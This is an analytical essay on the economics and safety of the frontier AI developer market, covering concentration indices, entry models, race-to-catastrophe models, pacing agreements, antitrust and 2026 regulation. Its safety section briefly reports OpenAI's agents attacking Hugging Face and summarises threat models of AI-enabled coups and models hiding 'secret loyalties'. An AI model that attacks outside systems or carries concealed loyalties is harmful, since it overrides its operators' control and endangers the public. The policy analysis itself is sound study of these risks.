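Training costs are harder to establish. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a study that found such spending growing about threefold a year. At that rate, the computing power to train a leading model would cost roughly $3.8 billion in 2026. This extrapolation leaves out salaries and trial runs. Such growth cannot continue for long, because by 2030 training a single model would cost about $350 billion.

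In late 2026, Anthropic could nearly cover its costs from sales, OpenAI depended on investors, and Google's developer had a parent with a profitable advertising business. The market did not look about to shrink to one developer. But OpenAI had so far received $11 billion of its latest funding round, about as much as it lost in a quarter, and investors were becoming uneasy about AI spending financed by debt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. That commitment equals nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Anthropic can meet it only if it keeps growing quickly.

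### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities summarise a market with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one of those four bought another, the shares would be 50%, 25% and 25%, and the index would rise to 3,750. American antitrust agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

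The result depends on which firms one treats as independent. At the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 per cent and Google 7 per cent. Counted separately, these three contribute 2,470 to the index. OpenAI and Microsoft were both selling OpenAI's models, and if they count as one supplier the figure is 4,810.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each stage of the AI supply chain as of July 2026. Use of AI models scored about 1,150, roughly what nine equal firms would produce. Cloud computing scored 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, comes from three firms and scored 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into a working chip, scored 8,100, the square of the roughly 90 per cent share held by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Akimitsu leaves out the squares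 of small shares that his sources don't report separately. If one firm did all the remaining packaging, the index would be 8,200.

Akimitsu concludes that the public debate focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry. The score for models may be too low, though. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, and its users are probably more willing to switch models than a hospital with one long contract. The score also measures usage rather than revenue. If all other developers together had earned as much as OpenAI in the third quarter, the index by revenue would be at least 2,800.

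Akimitsu also measures concentration in the model market by who releases the models. By developer, the index was only about 490 in 2025. By country, it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The 2026 figure is provisional, since it rests on 23 models released by July. The 2025 figure covers 164 "frontier" models, or nearly one every two days, and they cannot all have been close to the best of their time. Neither index measures how many firms are at the frontier. The index by country still matters to a government outside the United States and China, because a single export order from Washington could cut it off from every American developer.

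Concentration in chip production limits what adding another developer can achieve. Akimitsu points out that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a rise in its price hardly matters, but a factory that needs gallium and cannot get any has to stop. A halt in advanced packaging would likewise hit every developer that relies on TSMC, however many there were.

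### Room for four

Economists estimate how many firms a market can hold by modelling firms entering until one more would lose money. A simple version uses *Cournot competition*, in which firms sell the same product, each decides how much to supply, and total supply determines the price. Suppose customers spend a fixed amount *S* a year on frontier models, so if the price halves they buy twice as much (unit-elastic demand). Each of *N* identical developers pays a fixed cost *F* a year to stay at the frontier, plus *c* for each query.

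The firms then settle on a price of *cN*/(*N* − 1), and each has *S*/*N*² left after paying its running costs. A developer stays as long as this covers *F*, so

*S*/*N*² ≥ *F*, which means *N* ≤ √(*S*/*F*).

As an invented example, suppose *S* is $100 billion and *F* is $5 billion. The ratio *S*/*F* is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the market has room for four developers. Each has $6.25 billion left to cover its fixed cost of $5 billion. With a fifth developer, each would have only $4 billion left, and one would have to leave.

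The number of developers the market can sustain rises with the square root of spending per dollar of fixed cost, so doubling the number requires four times as much spending per dollar. If fixed costs and spending grow at the same rate, the number does not change. The forecast depends on whether the required investment or expected profits will grow faster, which Korinek and Vipra could not tell.

The formula's answer varies widely depending on which costs count as fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. If the only fixed cost were one training run at the extrapolated $3.8 billion, the market would sustain five developers. But a developer also pays for researchers, failed experiments and work on later models. OpenAI's revenue and operating loss imply costs of about $21 billion in that quarter. If half of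 those costs were fixed, *F* would be about $42 billion a year and the market would sustain only one developer. Including other developers' revenue would raise both answers.

An official who wants a better forecast should therefore find out which of the developers' costs are fixed. She could require developers to disclose this before she considers any request for help. She should also allow for differences between real models, which let more firms survive than the formula implies, and for rich parent companies, which may keep a developer going at a loss for years.

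### When developers bid up the cost

In the free-entry model, the fixed cost is given, but developers choose how much to spend on training. An *endogenous sunk cost* is spending on quality that a firm raises as its market grows and cannot recover. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, developed the idea in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), a study of food and drink companies that compete through advertising. He found that a market where firms compete through this kind of spending can stay concentrated however large it becomes.

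Let the cost of a model of quality *u* be *F* = *F*₀*u*^β, where *F*₀ sets the general level of costs. With β = 2, doubling the quality costs four times as much, and with β = 4 it costs 16 times as much. Customers choose the best quality for the price, and competition otherwise works as before. Two conditions then hold in equilibrium:

- A small improvement in quality earns just what it costs, which requires 2*S*(*N* − 1)²/*N*³ = β*F*.
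- Entry continues until profits disappear, so *F* = *S*/*N*².

Putting the second equation into the first gives

*N* + 1/*N* − 2 = β/2.

The solution is 2.6 firms for β = 2 and 3.7 for β = 4, or two or three whole firms. The size of the market has dropped out of the equation. If customers spend ten times as much, developers spend ten times as much on training, and the market sustains the same number of developers. *F*₀ has dropped out as well, so a subsidy that made computing power cheaper for every developer would improve their models without adding developers.

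The industry's history fits Sutton's explanation quite well. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, and by late 2026 two companies alone were earning at 36 times that rate. If the fixed cost had stayed constant, the market should have had room for about six times as many developers. Yet Goldstein and Salib count only three or four at the leading edge. This does not prove Sutton's explanation, since training could have become more expensive for other reasons.

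Goldstein and Salib's argument about cheap imitation is also the main objection to applying Sutton's model to AI. The model assumes that every firm pays the full cost of its own quality. If imitators can match a rival's quality for less, more firms can survive. Specialisation also leaves room for more firms, because a developer with the best model for chemists doesn't have to outspend one that serves programmers. Officials can't simply look up β, because it depends on how much more customers would pay for a better model rather than on the model's test scores.

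### The market can also hold too many

If the market will sustain only four developers, adding a fifth might not benefit society. N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston explained why in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986). A new firm takes some of its customers from existing firms. It counts their money as income, but society gains nothing when a customer merely changes supplier, and it has to pay the new firm's fixed cost. So when firms sell the same product, more of them may enter than would be best.

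The invented market with *S* = $100 billion and *F* = $5 billion shows the effect. The last column adds up the gains and losses of customers and firms.

| Developers | Price of a query | Annual profit of each | Total benefit a year, compared with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00*c* | $20.0 billion | −$7.1 billion |
| 3 | 1.50*c* | $6.1 billion | 0 |
| 4 | 1.33*c* | $1.3 billion | −$1.6 billion |
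| 5 | 1.25*c* | −$1.0 billion | −$5.1 billion |

The combined gains to customers and developers are highest with three developers, although four enter the market. When the fourth enters, customers gain $11.8 billion from the lower price and the newcomer makes $1.3 billion, but the other three lose $14.6 billion between them.

This calculation gives a dollar for a shareholder the same weight as a dollar for a customer. An official who cares mainly about customers would prefer four developers to three, and competition authorities often take that view. Mankiw and Whinston also recognised that the result can reverse when products differ, because a newcomer with an original product may create more value than it can charge for. That gives an economic reason for Corrigan's view that another copy would add little.

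A subsidy might not increase the number of developers. With five developers in the example, each loses $1 billion a year. If the government covers one developer's loss, the other four still lose money, and one of them will eventually give up. Taxpayers would then be paying $1 billion a year for a market with four developers, the same number it would have without the subsidy. The government would have to cover every developer's loss to keep all five.

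Even then, a fifth developer would cost society $3.5 billion a year more than its effect on prices was worth. To justify that loss, it would have to bring benefits that prices don't reflect, such as pursuing a method the others have neglected, giving hospitals and ministries a fallback, or reducing the power of any one company. Any danger it creates has to be subtracted from those benefits.

The case for lending to a failing developer depends on how many developers the market can sustain. If there are four and the market can still sustain four, a replacement should appear as long as entry is open, and a loan may mainly protect the present owners. If costs have risen so much that the market can sustain only three, the failing developer will need another loan for each later training run. The government could then justify the loans only by what a fourth developer adds beyond lower prices.

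### Signs of a coming collapse

An official watching for the market to shrink to one or two developers should start with the ratio of customers' spending to the fixed cost of staying at the frontier. In the simple model, the market can sustain three developers only while that ratio is at least nine. She would have reason to worry if fixed costs grew faster than the whole market's revenue for a year or two, though a few bad quarters would prove little. OpenAI's third quarter of 2026 was mildly reassuring, since revenue rose by nearly half while the operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

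She should also measure how long other developers take to match the leader. In 2024 a lead could last a few days. A delay that grew from months to a year and kept growing would be a serious sign, especially if the leader was using an unreleased model to build the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could leave competitors ever further behind. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making such a loop the core of the company's plan and warning that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails. A company's statements to investors are weak evidence that the loop works. The gap between the leader's internal model and its rivals' best model would be much better evidence, but a regulator may need legal powers to measure it.

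Some developers will leave the frontier without closing. One might stop pre-training and adapt a rival's model instead, or, as Inflection did, license its technology to a larger company that hires its staff. Its chatbot may remain available, so counting brands would overstate the number of frontier developers. Officials should check each year which companies have trained a new frontier model from scratch.

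Customers' behaviour is another guide. If the leader raises its prices and hardly any customers leave, its rivals no longer restrain its pricing, though open models that lag the frontier may still limit what it can charge. Low prices are harder to interpret, because they can reflect either healthy competition or selling at a loss before a shake-out, as the digital platforms did. OpenAI's aggressive price cuts in 2026, which helped it recover some momentum, could fit either explanation. It matters more whether the weaker developers could survive at current prices if their investors stopped funding them.

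Finally, she should look at who can still raise money. If the leader can raise it easily while the third and fourth developers cannot pay for their next training run, the number of developers will probably soon fall. If none of them can raise money, investors have more likely decided that AI will earn less than they had hoped. A subsidy for one extra developer would not fix that, and the government would do better to keep essential services running while the industry cuts costs.

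## Whether more developers make AI safer

Funding an extra developer may be a bad use of public money if it makes a catastrophe more likely, even if the developer brings benefits that aren't reflected in market prices. People who want fewer developers worry mainly about accidents, which become more likely if rivals pressure one another to skip tests. Those who want more developers worry about dependence on a single organisation, whose mistakes would affect everyone and whose managers could use the technology to take power.

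### Why rivals may cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known formal argument for limiting the number of developers. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

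Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε, but the team bears that cost only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. Gain and cost balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

*s* = µ/(*en*)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. With µ and *e* both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 75 per cent with four. Extra teams raise the danger because each has a smaller chance of winning and therefore less to lose from its own recklessness.

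Adding teams can also lower the risk if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only the weak teams then gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, the formula for this case still gives a risk that rises from 56 per cent with two teams to 72 per cent with five. At µ = 5, where skill counts for much more than haste, the risk falls from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

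All of this assumes one race with one winner, a single choice of safety level, and precautions that always slow development. The last assumption is doubtful for ordinary faults, because customers will pay for a coding agent that doesn't delete their files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that fierce competition should increase safety spending for many types of accident, but that frontier companies neglect research into rare catastrophes. There is little evidence on either side. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that nobody had directly studied safety investment in the AI market, and relied instead on comparisons with other industries, such as early airlines, which sometimes skimped on safety when profit margins were low.

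Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops the single winner-takes-all gamble. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. Going slower usually helps, because safety research continues in the meantime. A developer accepts another month's delay only if that month cuts the accumulated hazard by at least

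*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from a month's head start, and π the share of the industry's value that goes to whoever wins commercial leadership. With Gan's numbers this hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. If the developers acted as one, it would be 0.25 per cent. They hurry because each bears only part of the danger it creates and because a head start takes the prize from somebody else.

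The resulting chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two developers, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model around it, so these figures are not forecasts. The differences between them are more useful than the levels. A third developer adds 22 percentage points of risk, a fourth adds 6 and a fifth adds nothing, because by then every developer is racing as fast as the model allows. Gan also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. When he instead lets each new developer add its own hazard, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

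Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result with a different approach in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed. Past a critical number, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. The paper does not conclude that consolidation is always the answer, however. In some of the environments it models, the entry of a cautious public developer also improves matters, so the effect of a new entrant depends on what kind of developer it is, as well as on how many there are.

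### Which developer a subsidy helps

Government subsidies to one developer change how its rivals behave. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a fixed prize, but it may also make safety harder to achieve. The parameter θ measures how much harder.

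When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power for all of them makes a disaster more likely if θ > α/β. Here θ is the percentage by which a 1 per cent gain in performance cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster, and α and β measure how fast safety and performance, respectively, improve with computing power. If both improve with the square root of computing power, α/β is 1, so cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely when a 1 per cent gain in performance cuts those odds by more than 1 per cent.

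In the model, a large enough subsidy for one developer pushes the chance of disaster towards zero, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be more careful. A small subsidy may only intensify the race. Suppose that one of two developers turns computing power into performance more efficiently. If performance and safety conflict fairly strongly, subsidising the more efficient developer is safer than subsidising the weaker one or both. If they conflict even more strongly, subsidising neither is safest. A loan that helps a struggling developer catch up is therefore a poor choice in these conditions, though it can be the better choice when performance and safety hardly conflict.

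Jensen and colleagues find that funding the more careful developer often backfires when the developers differ only somewhat in caution, because the less careful one cuts more corners to keep up. Such funding helps more reliably when only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy.

These results come mainly from a model with two players who cannot leave the race and face no new entrants. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at many parameter values but did not prove them. The result about the very large subsidy also holds only if the prize is fixed. If a more capable model is worth more money, the favourite has a reason to keep rushing after its rivals have given up. Jensen and colleagues, like Armstrong and colleagues and Gan, count only disasters as harm, so a developer that wins safely and then abuses its position counts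 as harmless in all of these models.

### What a single developer puts at risk

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a monoculture can do harm even when no system fails, which adds to Corrigan's worry about shared weaknesses. If two employers use the same algorithm to rank the same pool of applicants, the second to hire takes the next person on the same list, and any mistakes in the ranking affect both. If they judge separately, one may hire a strong candidate whom the other missed. The algorithm can be more accurate than either employer's own judgement and still leave both with worse hires overall.

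Adding developers fixes this only if their models make different mistakes. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) points out that the leading models share much of their architecture and training data and run mostly on Nvidia's chips. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

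If developers fail independently rather than together, losing every AI service at once is less likely, but a disaster that needs only one careless developer is more likely. Advocates of diversity tend to overlook this tradeoff. If each of four developers has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year and their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is less than one in a million, which is excellent for a hospital that needs one working model. But the chance that at least one fails is 7.8 per cent, which is bad if any single failure could be a catastrophe. If the four can only fail together, both chances are 2 per cent.

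Rivals also make it easier to judge whether a developer is being careful. If a company tells its regulator that a safety test is impossible and a competitor is already running it, the regulator can see that the claim is false. Competitors can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the pilot as an example of joint testing that could find blind spots peculiar to one developer. Most of this benefit comes from having a second developer, though, and a fourth adds much less.

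The most serious argument for having more developers is about political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that anyone seizing a country has so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. AI systems could do their work and would not refuse. According to prue's summary of the paper, a small group might build systems loyal to one leader, hide "secret loyalties" in models that others use, or keep the best tools for strategy, hacking and weapons design to itself.

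Having several developers makes each of these harder. A group that controls one company has no monopoly on the tools, and rivals with comparable models may be able to detect a hidden loyalty or defend against an attack. But four developers disperse power very little if one is a year ahead, and their number would not constrain a government that could command all four.

### One joint project

Some people would accept the concentration if it ended the race. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading companies. The partners would first buy a generation of advanced chips and train one frontier model on them as a pilot. If that went well, they would repeat it at a larger scale and then absorb the remaining private projects. Belfield would still allow private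 training, but chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, and other developers would get them a generation later.

Belfield compares the allied project with private and purely national ones on seven criteria. He ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding an adversarial race, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements in a debate he considers unsettled. He also admits that the plan "would be a concentration of power", from perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one, and that it might stifle the variety of approaches that competition produces. He replies that rising costs are already concentrating the industry, so the alternative may be a single company that is not accountable to any electorate.

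That is a fair reply if the market is heading for one developer, but the evidence from late 2026 doesn't show that it is. His argument about misuse also depends on several governments taking part. Yet he expects Washington to make the decisions, while the allies would be consulted and could leave but would have no formal vote. An ally that had paid for machines on American soil might find leaving expensive.

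Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, also at Forethought, tentatively opposed centralisation in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), mainly because it would concentrate power. They were unsure that it would even reduce racing. A merger would end the contest among Western companies, but China might see a government project as a greater threat and speed up.

### Weighing accidents against abuse

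An invented example shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that each developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance that somebody abuses AI to seize power is 10 per cent if there is one developer and 2 per cent if there are four. If these risks are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* × (1 − *a*),

where *p* is the chance of disaster at each developer, *N* the number of developers and *a* the chance of abuse. With one developer that is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8 per cent. With four it is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.98, or 9.6 per cent, so four are safer.

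| Chance of disaster at each developer | Total risk with one | Total risk with four |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| 2.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3% | 12.7% | 13.2% |

The two are level at about 2.8 per cent, and at 3 per cent the ranking reverses. Racing weakens the case for four developers, because a single developer has nobody to race. If competition raises each of the four developers' risk from 2 per cent to 2.6 while a single developer's stays at 2, the advantage of having four disappears. If it raises each one's risk to 3 per cent, the overall risk is 13.2 per cent with four developers and 11.8 per cent with one.

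No one can measure these quantities to within a percentage point. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are 5 to 10 per cent, and an AI Futures Project estimate of 75 per cent for an unrestrained race. The example also treats an accident and a seizure of power as equally bad, which many people would dispute. An official's claim that more developers are safer, or that fewer are, rests mostly on her guesses about *p* and *a*.

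The official with the failing developer has a narrower choice, between three developers and four. If each has a 2 per cent risk of an accident, keeping the fourth adds nearly two percentage points to the overall risk. Keeping it improves safety only if losing it would raise the chance of abuse from 2 per cent to about 4. That is plausible if the buyer is the market leader and would pull far ahead, but much less so if the failing developer is well behind and the other three are evenly matched.

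### Restraint in 2026

Developers' behaviour in 2026 gives some evidence of how strongly competition pushes them. In February Anthropic, which had made caution part of its identity, dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company's decision that it could not be cautious alone is close to what the race models predict.

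OpenAI's conduct fits the models less well. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it suspended one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported, and Reuters relayed a report that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. It did this in a quarter when Anthropic was outselling it. So competition does not rule out restraint, at least for a company whose systems have just caused trouble in public. These pauses don't show whether a developer would stop before an incident.

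One developer's pause may also achieve little. In Gan's model, if one of three developers slows almost to a halt, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three slow down together.

That is the reasoning behind Amodei's call in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly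 protect the incumbents and their profits.

The agreement that followed was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Gan notes that it has no penalties and no limit on the pace of development. In his model, raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent cuts the risk from 75 to 54 per cent. The risk would fall further if the developers did not respond by racing faster.

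Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two rival firms could slow down without any government. Their firms can change speed at any time, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's technology has run ahead of a steadily advancing safety threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate α − β. If both keep to the speed of safety progress, which is a fraction *g* of full speed, profits grow at *g*(α − β). Starting level with each other and with the safety threshold, they do better by pacing together only if the effective hazard from racing is at least

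(1 − *g*)(α − β).

For two firms to gain from pacing rather than racing, the yearly risk of disaster from racing has to be at least as large as the profit growth they would give up. If profits grow by 10 per cent a year under racing and 5 per cent under pacing, that risk has to reach 5 per cent a year. Two firms that cared only about their own profits could therefore race knowing that they ran a 4 per cent risk of disaster every year. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

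Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a while, since a firm that breaks the pace can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues had found that information about capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous. The findings differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can respond only by taking more risk, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up. Real developers are closer to the second case because they train one model after another and watch each other closely. This strengthens the argument for disclosing what companies have built internally. But Fudenberg and Koh's result is for two firms, and with four, each would have more rivals to watch and more reasons for suspicion.

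### Agreements between competitors

An agreement among competing companies to slow down together and hold back new products looks like a cartel, which creates a legal problem for them. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter useful cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. By late 2026 the laboratories were asking for an exemption from antitrust law.

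Much of what developers might do together probably needs guidance more than an exemption from antitrust law. Felstead's list includes testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety work and setting technical standards. Developers can do all of these and still compete on price and quality. American courts condemn price-fixing almost automatically but judge most other cooperation by a "rule of reason", which weighs the cooperation's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies this test to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting.

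A joint pause is harder to defend, because it deliberately keeps better products from customers. It would also suit a leading developer that wanted to keep its position without competing. If Congress grants an antitrust exemption, it should cover only the pause, not discussions of prices, customers or wages. An outside body, not the companies, should confirm that a danger threshold has been crossed, and the exemption should expire unless Congress renews it. Smaller developers need protection from terms that only the largest can meet. Congress could also ask for something in return, such as open releases of older models.

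A law that limited the pace of every frontier developer would be better than a private agreement, because developers would be obeying Congress rather than each other and none could opt out. Gan's figures suggest that such a rule could do more for safety than losing a competitor. The chance of catastrophe is 47 per cent with three developers under a common rule that delays them by at most 12 months, compared with 53 per cent with two developers racing freely. This comparison leaves out foreign developers. An American law would not bind them, but closing down an American company would not slow them either.

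Several firms can coordinate on safety and remain competitors, as long as the coordination stays narrow. If four companies agreed on when to train, what to test and which requests to refuse, they would act increasingly like one developer. An accident could still happen at any of the four, but the public would have less of the protection against abuse that was the reason for wanting several developers.

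## Keeping entry open: limits on the state and on dominant firms

Nobody knows how many frontier developers would be safest, but governments can remove unfair obstacles to entry without knowing this. Some obstacles come from the government's own rules and purchasing decisions, and others come from companies that already control computing power or access to customers. A government may have good reason for a rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market, even if the rule also keeps out the model's developer. It has much less reason to burden newcomers without making anyone safer, or to tolerate a contract that serves only to deny a rival chips.

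### Whom the safety laws spare

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act spare small developers mainly through a threshold for *training compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model. The AI Act requires nearly every developer of a general-purpose model to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

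SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. All of them have to publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, also have to publish a detailed safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect in January 2027.

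A startup that builds a tutoring app or trains a small model for hospitals will stay well below both thresholds. If a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each and gets 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, training with 10²⁵ operations costs roughly $14 million, and training with 10²⁶ costs roughly $140 million.

A new frontier developer will exceed the compute threshold, because its training runs have to be comparable to the leaders'. The revenue threshold therefore affects the number of frontier developers more than the compute threshold does. A company with 60 employees, $2 billion from investors and no sales would have the lighter duties in California, but in Europe it would have the same systemic-risk duties as Google. California's approach makes entry easier but reduces safety somewhat, since a model can be dangerous before it earns anything.

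Compute thresholds also go out of date. As chips become cheaper, a fixed number of operations will cover models that are years behind the frontier, and the burden will shift from leading developers to those behind them. The European Commission can raise its threshold without new legislation. In California, a state department will recommend updates every year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

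### What compliance costs

As a matter of arithmetic, David Sacks is right to complain that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs and startups cannot. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 0.025 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 25 per cent for one that earns $20 million. Whether real rules have this effect depends on how much they cost and whom they cover.

Good figures on compliance costs for frontier developers are scarce. A 2021 study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, which the European Commission used in drafting the AI Act, estimated that setting up a quality-management system would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The estimate covers "high-risk" products such as software that screens job applicants. That expense would be serious for a firm of ten people but trivial for any company that trains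 frontier models.

Privacy law offers evidence of how such rules affect a market. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites when the EU's data-protection regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. The study suggests that a rule can hurt small suppliers even when they can afford to comply, because nervous customers prefer well-known suppliers.

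Paperwork is unlikely to determine how many frontier developers survive. In the invented market with $100 billion of spending and a fixed cost of $5 billion for each developer, the fourth developer has $1.25 billion a year left over. Compliance would have to cost each developer more than that to reduce the number to three. A compulsory delay could cost about that much. A developer that paid its fixed costs through a three-month pause and got nothing for them would lose $1.25 billion. That is the worst case, because the developer could keep selling its existing models and its rivals would be waiting too. Still, a legislator worried about entry should look harder at delays than at paperwork.

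*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from the incumbent OpenAI, calls for a federal law built on the California, New York and Illinois statutes that would override state laws on the same risks. The most capable models would need a government evaluation before release, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. That would protect newcomers from indefinite delays. OpenAI also wants a framework that avoids "locking today's industry structure into law". However, the startups it singles out for protection are those "building on top of frontier capabilities", which are potential customers of OpenAI. A startup that wanted to train a competing model would face the full requirements, and federal agencies could not use its model until the model had passed an evaluation.

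### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also block a specific developer, as when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026. The Pentagon had been using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

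On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps instead declare it essential to national security so that he could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred all companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) suspended these measures a month later. It explained that under them a firm that used Claude for its customer-service chatbot could not have remained a defence contractor, and added that no American company had received the supply-chain label before.

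The formal designation followed on 3 March. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto", that the company might disable or alter the model during a war, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. The first two points reflect a reasonable concern, because an army that relies on a model needs to know that the model will work when ordered. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

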